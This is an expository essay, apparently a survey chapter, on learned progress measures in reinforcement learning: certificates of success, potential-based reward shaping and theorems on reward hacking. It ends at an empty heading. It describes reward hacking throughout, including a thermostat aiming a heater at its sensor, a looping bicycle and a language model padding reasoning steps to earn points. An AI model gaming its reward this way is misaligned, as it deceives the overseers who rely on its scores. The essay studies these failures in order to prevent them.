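# Learned progress measures as certificates of success and as training targets

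## Progress measures and their two uses

A progress measure is a function that maps a system's current state to a number meant to show how far the system is from its goal. Examples include the distance remaining on a car's navigation screen and a chess program's estimate that White has a 70% chance of winning from the current position. A learned progress measure is fitted to data and is usually a neural network, which is a formula with a very large number of adjustable parameters.

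Engineers and researchers use progress measures in two ways. As a certificate, the measure forms part of a proof that a system will reach its goal. As a training target, it is the score that a learning algorithm tries to increase. The two uses have such different requirements that a measure can work well for one and fail completely for the other.

### Vocabulary

Most of the terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces several of them with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The *state* is the current temperature. The *action* is to turn the heater on or off. The *reward* is a number given at each step, 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, such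 as "on below 70, off otherwise". Training starts from a roughly random policy and, over many attempts, shifts it toward the choices that led to reward.

If training looked only at the next reward, the thermostat would never learn to heat a cold room, because the first minutes of heating earn nothing. The quantity to maximise is therefore the *return*, the sum of the rewards along a run, with later rewards counting for less. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

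return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 is worth 0.86 today if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so the quicker route has the higher value. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) gives another interpretation of γ, in which the run has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at every step, with no reward afterwards.

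The *value function* gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. Suppose the heater warms the room by one degree per step, the room loses one degree per step when the heater is off, and γ = 0.9. A room at 68°F receives a reward of 1 now and at every later step, so its value is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A room at 65°F receives nothing for three steps and then 1 at every step, so its value is 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. At 60°F the value is about 4.3. Both cold rooms have a reward of zero, but their values differ. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that a state can have a low immediate reward and a high value if it usually leads to states with high rewards.

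Nobody can compute the value function exactly except for very small problems. A *critic* is a learned estimate of it that the algorithm updates while the policy trains.

A *reward model* is a learned function that supplies the reward itself. The designers could ask the people in the room which of two afternoons felt more comfortable and fit a function to the answers, instead of writing down "within two degrees". Chatbot developers do roughly this. As Lambert describes it, people compare responses, and developers train a reward model to predict their preferences, then train the chatbot to score well on that model. The score usually covers the whole response, with no discounting (γ = 1).

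Developers also tend to subtract a penalty when the policy moves away from where it started. They measure the movement with the *KL divergence*, which compares the probabilities that two policies P and Q give to the same actions:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) log(P(a)/Q(a))

The divergence is zero when the two policies make identical choices. If the thermostat turned the heater on at 65°F half the time before training and nine times in ten after, the divergence in that state is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37.

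### Forms of progress measure

Distance to the goal, chance of success and expected remaining cost are each a value function for a particular choice of reward. Suppose the reward is 1 for reaching the goal, which ends the run, and 0 everywhere else. With γ = 1, the value of a state is the probability that the policy reaches the goal from there. With γ below 1 and no randomness, the value is γ raised to the number of steps left, so Murphy's 0.86 corresponds to fifteen steps. Control engineers count costs instead of the rewards used in reinforcement learning. If every step costs 1, the expected number of steps remaining is the negative of the value.

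These readings become ambiguous when chance and discounting are both present. At γ = 0.99, a value of 0.86 might mean certain arrival in fifteen steps, or an 86% chance of arriving immediately and otherwise never. The readings also all depend on the policy. A grandmaster and a beginner have different chances of winning from the same chess position, so a learned score applies only to a particular policy.

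Percentage complete is a looser notion, common in robotics. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, survey models that estimate from camera images how much of a task a robot has finished. Some output a percentage, others the change from one moment to the next or only a ranking of two video clips. The training labels very often come from elapsed time, so the frame halfway through a recording of a successful attempt gets the label 50%. Such labels are easy to produce in large numbers, but they assume that progress is proportional to time. If a robot spends a minute lining up a part, its progress stays flat for that minute and then jumps. The image may also lack the information needed to judge progress. Zhang and colleagues note that a robot picking up its second object can look just like the same robot picking up its first.

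### The function as a certificate

An early proof that uses a progress measure appears in a three-page paper Alan Turing wrote in 1949 on how to verify a program that calculates factorials by repeated addition. Wiedijk recounts in *A large routine* that Turing used what computer scientists now call a variant to show that the program stops. A variant is a quantity that gets smaller as the program runs and cannot get smaller forever.

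The same argument works for the thermostat. Let V be the number of degrees between the room's temperature and the comfortable band from 68 to 72°F, with V = 0 inside the band. Suppose we check every temperature from 40 to 90°F outside the band and find that one step under the policy lowers V by one. Then we know, without running the heater, that a room at 60°F, where V = 8, will be comfortable within eight steps.

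The proof only needs V to fall everywhere it should, so V does not have to be accurate. Doubling or squaring V would not change the conclusion, even though the new values would be wrong as counts of the steps remaining. Conversely, a critic that is within 1% of the true value in every state can still rise on a step where it should fall, and the proof then fails at that step.

For physical systems, the best-known certificates are Lyapunov functions, energy-like quantities that decrease along every path toward the goal. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) surveys attempts to learn these and related functions with neural networks. The conditions must hold for every state in a given region, and they depend on the policy because the policy determines the next state. If someone retrains the policy, the old proof doesn't apply to the new version unless the conditions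 are checked again and still hold.

The same function can still serve as both a training target and a certificate. Dawson and colleagues describe methods that train a policy and a candidate certificate at the same time, each adjusting to the other. During training, the candidate is a training target like any other. It becomes a certificate when both networks have stopped changing and the final pair passes a check over the whole region.

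### The function as a target

When the function is a target, training moves the policy toward whatever scores well. Suppose the thermostat controls a swivelling heater and the score depends on the thermometer reading. In last winter's records, the reading matches the room temperature because nobody pointed the heater at the thermometer. A policy trained on the reading may well learn to point it there, since that is the fastest way to reach 70, and the score would then rise while the room stayed cold.

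Researchers call this *reward hacking*: behaviour that raises the *proxy reward*, which the policy trains on, without raising the *true reward*, which is what the designers wanted. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studies it in a traffic simulator where a few self-driving cars share the road with many human drivers. The true reward is the negative of all vehicles' total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are clearly correlated under a base policy that imitates ordinary human driving. Training the self-driving cars on average speed broke this correlation and made commutes longer than under the base policy. The same thing happened in simulations of pandemic response and blood glucose control, and in training a language model on a reward model.

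Their definition of reward hacking builds on this pattern. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the states and actions that the base policy visits, and optimising the proxy must produce a policy with lower true reward than the base policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the same test. The test is demanding because a policy that games its score but still earns slightly more true reward than the base policy does not count as reward hacking.

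A little algebra shows what goes wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues write μ(s, a) for the share of time, suitably discounted, that a policy spends in state s taking action a. The return, rescaled to a per-step average, is the reward averaged over μ. It follows that the proxy overstates a policy's performance by

Σ μ(s, a) × [proxy(s, a) − true(s, a)]

Training changes μ, the weights on the errors in the square brackets, even if the errors themselves stay the same. Suppose the score is perfect except in one situation, where it is too high by 100. The base policy meets that situation once in 10,000 steps, so the average error on its own data is 0.01. A policy that spends half its time in that situation has a score inflated by an average of 50 per step.

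Scores that are too low do less harm of this kind. They lead training to steer the policy away, and the policy misses an opportunity there.

Lambert considers over-optimisation unavoidable whenever a learned model supplies the reward. That seems right for training that goes on without limit, but a policy trained on a proxy doesn't always end up worse than it began. Laidlaw and colleagues added a penalty for visiting different states from the base policy, and got policies that beat the base policy on the true reward. The usual KL penalty compares choices of action instead, and a small change in those can lead to quite different states, as when one extra turn of a steering wheel puts a car on another road.

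### Why accuracy on recorded data is not enough

Testing a learned certificate on held-out data, the natural test for a learned function, leaves the states between the data points unchecked. The standard training method in the survey by Dawson and colleagues samples states at random, measures how badly the function violates each condition there, and adjusts the network until the violations vanish. They warn that zero violation on the sample "does not guarantee that the certificate is valid". Their introductory example, a pendulum with two state variables, uses 10,000 sampled states, equivalent to a grid with 100 values per variable. Their next example, a spacecraft, has six state variables. A grid of 10,000 points would then have fewer than five values per variable, and the function could violate the conditions in the gaps between them.

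More data from the same source may not help either. If the thermostat's fuel line freezes below 45°F, V will fall at every step in a log from a mild winter. The claim about rooms from 40 to 90°F will still be false, because one state where V doesn't fall is enough to disprove it.

When a progress measure is used as a training target, the test data come from the wrong policy. They show how accurate the score is on states visited by an earlier policy or a human demonstrator, but training then produces a policy that visits different states. In the numerical example above, a test on 1,000 randomly chosen steps would miss the faulty situation about nine times in ten. In robotics, according to Zhang and colleagues, a common test is whether a model gives later frames of a successful demonstration higher scores than earlier ones. A score that measured only elapsed time would pass that test perfectly,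 but a robot trained on it would learn nothing about the task.

Collecting fresh data from the new policy helps to some extent. A critic gets this data automatically because it keeps learning from the states that the current policy reaches, while a frozen reward model does not. But a critic only learns to predict the reward it receives, so even a perfect critic will predict the wrong thing if the reward is wrong.

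### Kinds of evidence

A theorem applies to every system that meets its assumptions. It can establish that a fall in V implies arrival at the goal, or that a certain penalty limits the damage from a bad proxy, but it does not establish that a particular neural network meets the assumptions. Learning algorithms with guarantees are designed to keep those assumptions true throughout training, though the guarantee usually applies to an idealised algorithm that the working code only approximates.

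A program called a verifier tries to prove that a network meets the conditions throughout a stated region. If it succeeds, the proof applies only to that network, policy and region, and it holds for the real machine provided that the equations describe the machine correctly.

Controlled experiments are the most direct way to detect a policy that raises its score without making progress on the task, because the experimenter keeps a measure of the true reward that the policy never trains on. They can show that a gap between the score and the true reward exists in the settings tested, and how it grows with more training. They require a true reward that someone can measure, which rules out many of the tasks for which people want learned measures.

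Developers' reports on released systems can show that a failure occurs at the scale that matters in practice, but they are weaker evidence of its cause. Developers choose what to publish, seldom repeat an expensive training run without the score suspected of causing the failure, and often have no better measure of success to compare that score with.

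## Shaping rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a policy to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a target. A reward for arrival alone would have been nearly useless at first, because a bicycle moving at random almost never arrives. They added a reward for riding toward the target, but no penalty for riding away from it. In the first experiments, the bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their diagnosis that the reward function was in fact rewarding this behaviour. On every lap, the bicycle received a reward while it pointed at the target and no penalty while it pointed away.

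*Shaping* is extra reward added to guide learning. It is the most direct way to turn a progress measure into a training target, but it can lead to reward hacking, as in the early case of the circling bicycle. One form of shaping rules out this failure for any progress measure.

### A bicycle with three states

Suppose the bicycle can be at A (the start), B (halfway) or G (the goal). Reaching G gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. A progress measure Φ scores the three states 0, 0.5 and 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Without shaping, riding from A through B to G earns 0.9, because the reward comes on the second step and is discounted once. Going back and forth between A and B earns nothing.

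Now pay for every gain in Φ and charge nothing for a loss. Riding to G earns 0.5 on the first step and 0.5 + 1 on the second, for a return of 0.5 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.85. The loop from A to B and back earns 0.5 on every other step, forever:

0.5 × (1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …) = 0.5 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.63

The best policy now never reaches the goal, even though Φ ranks the three states correctly. (A language model that earns a point for each plausible step of reasoning can exploit its reward in the same way, by adding steps.) A designer could fix this example by raising the reward at G from 1 to 2, which increases the direct route's return to 2.75. But the reward needed depends on γ. At γ = 0.99 the loop's return is about 25, and the reward at G would have to rise to match.

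### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that doesn't need patching. Take any function Φ of the state, which they call a potential function, and add this to the reward of each step:

γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state)

They prove that this addition does not change which policies are optimal. This holds whether Φ is a careful estimate, a neural network's output or a list of random numbers.

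To prove it, follow one run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and add up the discounted shaping rewards:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Multiplying out gives

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) + …

Each state's potential appears twice, once with a plus sign when the bicycle arrives and once with a minus sign when it leaves, and the two cancel. After T steps only the two ends of the sum are left:

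γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(s₀)

If the run goes on forever, γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the term with γᵀ shrinks to nothing. If the run ends, that term is zero provided that Φ is zero in the state where it ends. In both cases

shaped return = original return − Φ(s₀)

This holds for every single run, so it also holds for the average over runs. The policy has no say in where a run starts, which means that shaping lowers the expected return of every policy by the same amount. The best policy stays the best. ∎

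The argument proves that shaping preserves the order of all policies and the gaps between them, which is more than the theorem states. A policy that fell 0.05 short of the best before shaping still falls 0.05 short afterward. If a neural network is too small to represent the best policy, the best one it can represent also stays the same.

Klassen goes through a version of the proof that uses *Q-values*. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action and then following the policy. Shaping lowers the Q-values of all actions in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the action with the highest Q-value stays the same. This version is useful later because several extensions of the theorem fail at this step.

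On the three-state bicycle, we set Φ to 0 at G because the run ends there. The step from A to B earns 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45. The step back earns 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, or −0.45 after discounting, so each lap of the loop earns 0. Riding to G earns 0.45 on the first step and 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 on the second, for a discounted return of 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9. Both returns are the same as without shaping because Φ(A) happens to be 0.

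The proof requires that the shaping term use the same γ as the return and that Φ depend only on the state. If γ is 1, every policy must also be certain to eventually reach a terminal state (one that ends the run), as set out in Klassen's slides.

### Potentials where a run ends

Φ is set to zero at the goal, even though a progress measure ought to be highest there, because a nonzero value at a terminal state can change the best policy. Suppose we leave Φ(G) at 1. Riding to G then earns 0.9 + 0.9² × 1 = 1.71. Now add a ditch one step from A that ends the run and gives no reward, but that a badly trained Φ scores at 2. Riding into the ditch earns 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so it becomes the best policy. With Φ at zero in both terminal states, riding to G is the best policy again, because it earns 0.9 and the ditch earns 0.

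The rule for runs of finite length comes from *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grzes, 2017). *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) explains that each step adds potential that the following step subtracts, so when there is no following step, the added potential stays in the policy's total reward. The paper also points out that the rule covers runs that the experimenter cuts off after a fixed number of steps, whatever state the system is in. This is easy to overlook because nothing in the task distinguishes the last state of such a run from any other.

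### The sense in which the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also showed that potential-based shaping is the only safe addition, in the sense that any other may change the best policy unless one assumes something about the environment. (Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number is safe too, but it adds no guidance.)

The reason is easiest to see when γ = 1 and the added reward depends only on the states before and after a step. If this reward sums to zero around every loop of states, its total along a path from some fixed state depends only on where the path ends, like height gained on a walk. We can define that total as Φ, which makes the added reward a difference of potentials.

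Suppose instead that the shaping rewards around some loop sum to c > 0. We can construct an environment where each lap has an original reward of −c/2, the run has a small chance of ending on each lap, and there is also an exit. Under the original reward, the best policy leaves at once. Under the shaped reward, it stays and gains c/2 per lap. If the shaping rewards sum to −c, we can set the original reward to c/2 per lap, and shaping will make the best policy leave a loop where it should have stayed.

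The 1999 result concerns additions that must be safe in every environment. Other additions can still be harmless in a particular environment. For example, a bonus of 0.1 for the final step into G is not a difference of potentials, but on the three-state bicycle it only makes the best route better. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that such additions exist in any non-trivial environment. But to use one safely, the designer needs information about the environment that potential-based shaping doesn't require.

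### Plain differences

Designers often leave γ out of the shaping term and pay Φ(next) − Φ(now). It looks like the same thing, and with γ = 1 it is. With γ below 1, we can split it into two parts:

Φ(next) − Φ(now) = [γΦ(next) − Φ(now)] + (1 − γ)Φ(next)

The part in square brackets is potential-based shaping, which adds up to −Φ(s₀) over a run. The rest does not cancel. If the run goes on forever, the shaping rewards come to

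−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) × [Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …]

The policy therefore earns reward for as long as it stays where the score is high. Moving γ closer to 1 doesn't help, because a policy that stays forever in a state with score h collects (1 − γ) × h/(1 − γ) = h for every γ.

If Φ is highest at the goal and keeps its value there, this extra reward favors reaching the goal. On the three-state bicycle, the loop earns only about 0.26, while riding to G earns 1.85. But the extra reward can favor the wrong behavior if Φ is wrong somewhere. Suppose that the ditch still has its mistaken score of 2 but no longer ends the run, and that the bicycle can't get out. Sitting in the ditch then earns 2, more than riding to G. With γ in the formula, entering the ditch gives 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and each further step there subtracts 0.2. The discounted total of those deductions is 1.8, so the ditch earns nothing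 overall.

| Reward added | Loop between A and B | Ride to G | Sit in the ditch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Gains in Φ only | 2.63 | 1.85 | 2 |
| Plain differences | 0.26 | 1.85 | 2 |
| Potential-based, Φ = 0 at G | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

The charge of (1 − γ)Φ per step for standing still is what makes the potential-based form safe, and it is also why people are tempted to drop it. Müller and Kudenko show that, when Φ is positive, a small improvement δ earns a *negative* shaping reward whenever

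δ < Φ(now) × (1 − γ)/γ

At γ = 0.99, a robot that raises its score Φ from 0.500 to 0.504 receives a shaping reward of about −0.001. The sum over the run is still correct, but the shaping reward penalizes a step that made progress. When Φ is negative, small steps backward earn a positive reward.

In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) taught a simulated humanoid robot to run. Their controller makes 100 decisions a second, so the score usually changes very little from one decision to the next. Training was unstable with γ in the shaping term, so they set γ to 1 there and kept it at 0.99 for the return. They acknowledge that this gives up the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged.

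Jeon and colleagues compared three rewards, with ten training runs each. The first, the basic reward, was mainly for matching a commanded speed and turning rate. The second added direct rewards at every step for an upright torso, a body height near 0.60 metres and a tidy, symmetrical leg posture. The third turned the same three additions into potentials. The researchers judged all three on the basic reward alone, which is the right test of whether the additions had distorted the task.

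Potentials sped up learning only marginally, whereas most earlier studies, on grid-worlds and other small problems, had reported large gains. The clearer benefit was robustness to the weights of the added scores. When the experimenters varied each weight from a tenth to ten times its tuned value, performance with direct rewards got much worse at high weights, especially for the upright-torso score, since a running body has to lean and sway. Performance with potentials changed far less. The robot with direct rewards also ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the height specified in its reward, while the robot with potentials settled at 0.639 metres.

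The split above suggests why dropping γ did so little harm here. With γ = 0.99 in the return, plain differences amount to proper shaping plus a direct reward of 0.01 × Φ. At the tuned weights, this extra reward is between 1/100 and 1/500 of what the direct version gave for the same scores. The basic reward was already enough to produce a running robot, though an awkward one with its legs turned inward, so such a small addition did little to distort learning. It would be risky to expect the same on a task where the original reward is rare and the policy learns mainly from the score.

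### Shaping as a head start

The theorem concerns the policy at the end of learning, but people use shaping to reach that policy sooner. In *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, Laud and DeJong (2003) attribute the speedup to a shorter *reward horizon*, roughly how far ahead the learner has to look before the rewards separate good actions from bad ones.

For simple learners there is an exact account. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, considers Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table with one Q-value for each action in each state. After every step, it moves the entry for the action just taken part of the way toward

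reward + γ × (highest Q-value in the next state)

If a shaped learner's Q-table starts at zero and an unshaped learner's entries for each state s start at Φ(s), the two make the same updates when given the same experience. The shaped learner's reward includes the extra terms γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where s′ is the next state. The same terms enter the unshaped learner's update through its table, because its estimates are higher than the shaped learner's by Φ(s′) for the next state and by Φ(s) for the current one. By induction, the tables differ by exactly Φ(s) throughout training. This difference is the same for every action in a state, so a learner that picks actions by comparing Q-values, as all the usual selection rules do, makes the same choices with either table.

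A potential is thus a first guess at the value function, which training then overwrites, so a wrong Φ does no lasting damage but can waste a lot of time. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that if the first guesses are too low, finding a goal even once can take time exponential in the number of states and actions. If they are too high and the environment is deterministic, the time is only polynomial. Wiewiora proved the equivalence for tabular learning and extended it to several related algorithms, but left open the case of continuous states, where most neural networks are used.

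If Φ is a guess at the value function, the ideal Φ should be the true optimal value function, V\*, as Klassen concludes in his slides. With this potential, the shaped reward averages 0 for every optimal action and less than 0 for every other action, so the learner needs to look only one step ahead. In the grid-world experiments that Klassen describes, a move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction, and each step earns a reward of −1. The experiments therefore approximate V\* by setting Φ to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

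Müller and Kudenko used V\* itself as the shaping potential for a Q-learner on a 25-by-25 grid, and whether it learned still depended on its initial Q-values. When they were all 1, or all −1, it had not found a good policy after 100,000 steps. Starting at 0 worked quickly, though performance took a while to settle. When the values start at 1, each untried action looks better than the correct one, whose value is 0, so the learner has to try them all, possibly many times. When they start at −1, the first action it tries soon looks better than the untried ones, so the learner keeps choosing it even if it is poor.

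They fix this by adding a constant to Φ in every non-terminal state. Adding b/(γ − 1) raises the reward of every step between non-terminal states by b, and the right b cancels the mismatch between the rewards and the table's starting values. In their tests on a grid where only reaching the goal gave a reward, the learner found the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only when b matched the starting values.

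The constant causes a problem at the end of an attempt, where Φ must still be zero. In another version of the grid, each step gave a reward of −1 and γ was 0.95. With a table that starts at zero, the matching constant is −20. Any step that ends an attempt then earns roughly 20, even if the attempt ends because time runs out. Some of the training runs got stuck returning to a square where an earlier attempt had timed out, because the table had no entry for elapsed time and the learner credited the 20 points to the square. The theorem still held, and enough random exploration would eventually have corrected the error.

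### Potentials that change or depend on the action

A learned Φ usually changes while the policy trains, but the original proof assumed that it doesn't. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) removed that assumption. The shaping terms still cancel as long as the potential subtracted when the learner leaves a state is the same one added when it entered, so the program has to use each state's potential as it was on arrival. Suppose Φ(B) rises from 0.5 to 0.7 while the bicycle is at B. Arriving added 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If leaving subtracts the old value of 0.5, that is 0.45 after discounting, and the two cancel. If the program uses the new value instead, leaving subtracts 0.63 after discounting, and the visit has a net loss of 0.18 that is unrelated to the task. This extension still leaves the best policy unchanged, but, as Müller and Kudenko note, it loses the equivalence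 with starting values.

Φ can also depend on the action, which is useful for advice such as "brake here", but shaping can then make the policy choose the wrong action. The shaping rewards over a run still cancel down to one term, but that term is now −Φ(s, a), which depends on the action being chosen. In the three-state bicycle example without shaping, "go to G" at B has a Q-value of 1 under the best policy. Going back to A first has a Q-value of 0.81, because the reward then comes two steps later. If "go to G" has a potential of 0.5 and "go back" has a potential of 0, the shaped Q-values are 0.5 and 0.81, so the policy chooses "go back" even though the correct action has the higher potential. Adding Φ(s, a) back to the Q-values before comparing actions corrects this.

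In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) found this error in a method that Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues had proposed in 2015 for automatically turning any advice into a potential. The learner trains a second value function, with the sign-reversed advice as its reward, and uses it as Φ(s, a). Once Φ has settled, the shaping term reproduces the advice. Harutyunyan and colleagues concluded that there was nothing to add back because Φ started at zero. Behboudian and colleagues showed that the learner has to add back the current Φ, not the initial one.

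They tested this on a two-by-two grid with advice that rewarded moving away from the goal. Over 50 runs, the 2015 method did not converge to the best policy, even with more exploration, but the corrected method did. With helpful advice, however, the corrected method learned more slowly than a learner with no advice, because the current Φ, which it added back, was more negative than the Φ it had used for shaping. This difference biased it against the advised actions.

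This outcome is not very surprising. Advice can reward an agent for going in a loop. A shaping reward that faithfully reproduces the advice will also reward that loop, which no potential-based reward does.

Behboudian and colleagues then proposed a method that leaves the reward unchanged. The learner keeps separate estimates of the original return and of the advice, lets the advice influence its choice of action at first, and reduces that influence to zero over training. The method sped up learning with good advice on a larger grid and a pole-balancing task, and it recovered from bad advice on the small grid. However, they chose a faster decay for bad advice than for good, which a user can't do without knowing the quality of the advice.

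In 2025, Forbes and colleagues tested several of these ideas on a much harder problem, the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where points are so rare that a learner needs a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations. One earlier method leaves the best policy unchanged by subtracting all of the bonus on the last step, scaled up to offset discounting. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 on the first step of a 1,000-step game leads to a penalty of about 23,000 on the last. With this method, the learner never scored a point. A version that subtracts each bonus one step after giving it did significantly worse than the plain exploration bonus, which doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same. Forbes and colleagues also applied the fading tilt of Behboudian and colleagues to the size of the bonus. The learner did well until the bonus had nearly vanished, but then its performance fell and never recovered.

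Their own method adjusts the bonus only when it would change which actions look better than the current policy's average, and only enough to prevent that. All three variants beat the earlier invariant methods, and the one that phases the adjustment in gradually also beat the plain bonus by a statistically significant margin. The drawback is that the adjustment relies on a critic's value estimates. The proof starts from exact values, adds an assumption about which policies training can settle on, and extends to learned estimates only if their errors are bounded. Ng and colleagues' theorem is appealing mainly because it doesn't depend on such estimates.

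### Learned potentials in recent work

Learned shaping dates back to at least 2005, when Konidaris and Barto's *Autonomous Shaping* described a learner that predicts useful intermediate rewards from its experience on easier, related tasks. General-purpose models can now supply a progress measure for a task that nobody has demonstrated.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) did this for simulated robot arms that open doors, press buttons and flip switches. A small vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, picks which of two images from the robot's own attempts is closer to a goal described in a sentence. A neural network learns to score images so that the preferred one tends to score higher. Müller and Kudenko map the score to the range from 0 to 0.9 and use it as Φ. Because Φ stays below 1, the reward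 for success, the step that reaches the goal still gets a positive reward.

They compared this with an earlier method that learns the same kind of score but adds it directly to the success reward. The two methods helped about equally on two of five tasks, opening a window and opening a microwave. On the other three, adding the score directly hindered learning a good policy. Using the potential improved on the success reward alone in all five tasks. Each result comes from five training runs.

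The model's labels were right only 59% of the time for pressing a button, and for opening a drawer and a door they were no more accurate than always picking the same side. On the drawer and door tasks, learning with the potential still did slightly better than learning without it, whereas using the potential's value directly as a reward did worse.

A further experiment on the door replaced the vision-language model with a labeller of known accuracy, with 20 training runs at each accuracy level. From 60% accuracy upward, the learner learned faster with more accurate labels. With every label wrong, it learned slowly at first, since Φ now steered it away from the open door, but it still learned to open the door. It ended up ahead of the learner with no shaping, perhaps because the wrong score still made it explore.

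### What invariance leaves open

Müller and Kudenko describe their method as "inherently resilient against reward hacking". This is true of the score they add, but the original reward is as easy to hack as before, because shaping preserves the best policy for that reward even when it is badly designed. Suppose that each step gives a reward of −1, the goal is ten steps away and gives 5, and a ditch one step away ends the run. Without discounting, the reward totals −5 for riding to the goal and −1 for riding into the ditch. The best policy is to ride into the ditch under every potential, even one that measures the distance to the goal perfectly.

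Potential-based shaping can't replace a missing reward either. If the original reward is zero everywhere, every policy has the same shaped return, −Φ(s₀), so all policies are optimal. In the 2026 experiments, the simulator could compute a correct success signal for the robot arms. Many people want a learned progress measure because they have no such signal, and the theorem doesn't show them how to use Φ as the goal.

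Invariance also doesn't guarantee that training will find a good policy. The theorem compares the returns of policies and doesn't determine which of them a learning algorithm will find in the time available. The Q-learner with V\* as its potential found no good policy in 100,000 steps, even though shaping had left the best policy unchanged. On the harder robot tasks, in a simulated kitchen, the learned potentials helped, but training remained slow and unreliable.

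A successful policy is no evidence that its potential was accurate, because the guarantee holds for both Φ and −Φ. In the experiment with every label wrong, the robot still learned to open the door, but a progress bar showing Φ would have fallen as the door opened.

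## Theorems on optimising an imperfect reward

Without a sound reward to shape, the learned score has to serve as the reward itself, and its errors then change which policy is best. Several theorems give conditions under which training on such a score still helps, or at least does no harm. The theorems differ mainly in what they assume about the errors.

### Unhackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of rewards *hackable* if some policy has a higher expected return than another under the first reward but a lower one under the second. If no such policies exist, the pair is *unhackable*. Training on one reward as a proxy for the other is then safe, because no step that raises the proxy return can lower the true return.

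A robot enters a kitchen and cleans it with probability p, or otherwise skips it. If cleaning earns 2 and skipping earns 0, the expected return is 2p. Any other reward for these two actions also gives an expected return that is a straight line in p. Unless that line is flat, a proxy reward therefore ranks the robot's policies either in the same order as the true reward or in the reverse order.

If the robot also cleans a bedroom with probability q, the true return is 2p + q, and a slightly miscalibrated proxy gives 2p + 1.1q. Both rank the four deterministic policies in the same order. But moving from p = 0.5, q = 0.5 to p = 0.4, q = 0.69 raises the proxy return from 1.55 to 1.559 and lowers the true return from 1.5 to 1.49, so this pair of reward functions is hackable. On a plot of p against q, policies with equal true return lie on parallel lines, and so do policies with equal proxy return.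 Unless the two sets of lines have the same slope, some small change in p and q raises one return and lowers the other.

The same argument works in any environment with finitely many states and actions, because a policy's return is linear in μ, the share of time it spends on each action in each state. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies in the same order or one gives every policy the same return.

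The result still holds if we consider only policies whose proxy return is within some ε of the best, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, because both sets leave room for a small step in every direction. For a finite set of policies, however, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither equivalent to it nor constant, provided that at least two of the policies behave differently. In one of the paper's examples, a robot deterministically cleans or skips each of three rooms. If the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, a proxy that counts clean rooms is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

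No reward model fitted to limited data will rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, so Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They recommend validating the trained policy before deployment. But they acknowledge that their definition of hackability is very strict. It makes no distinction between a loss of 0.01 and a catastrophe, and it counts policies that training would never reach. In the two-room example, the proxy is hackable even though its best policy, always cleaning both rooms, is also the best under the true reward.

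*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the same definition to a set of two policies, the base policy and the best policy for a proxy corrected with feedback. The paper proves that the corrected proxy and the true reward are unhackable relative to that set. In effect, optimising the corrected proxy doesn't leave the designer worse off than with the base policy. This property is much weaker, but it is probably closer to what most designers want.

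### Rewards with the same best policies

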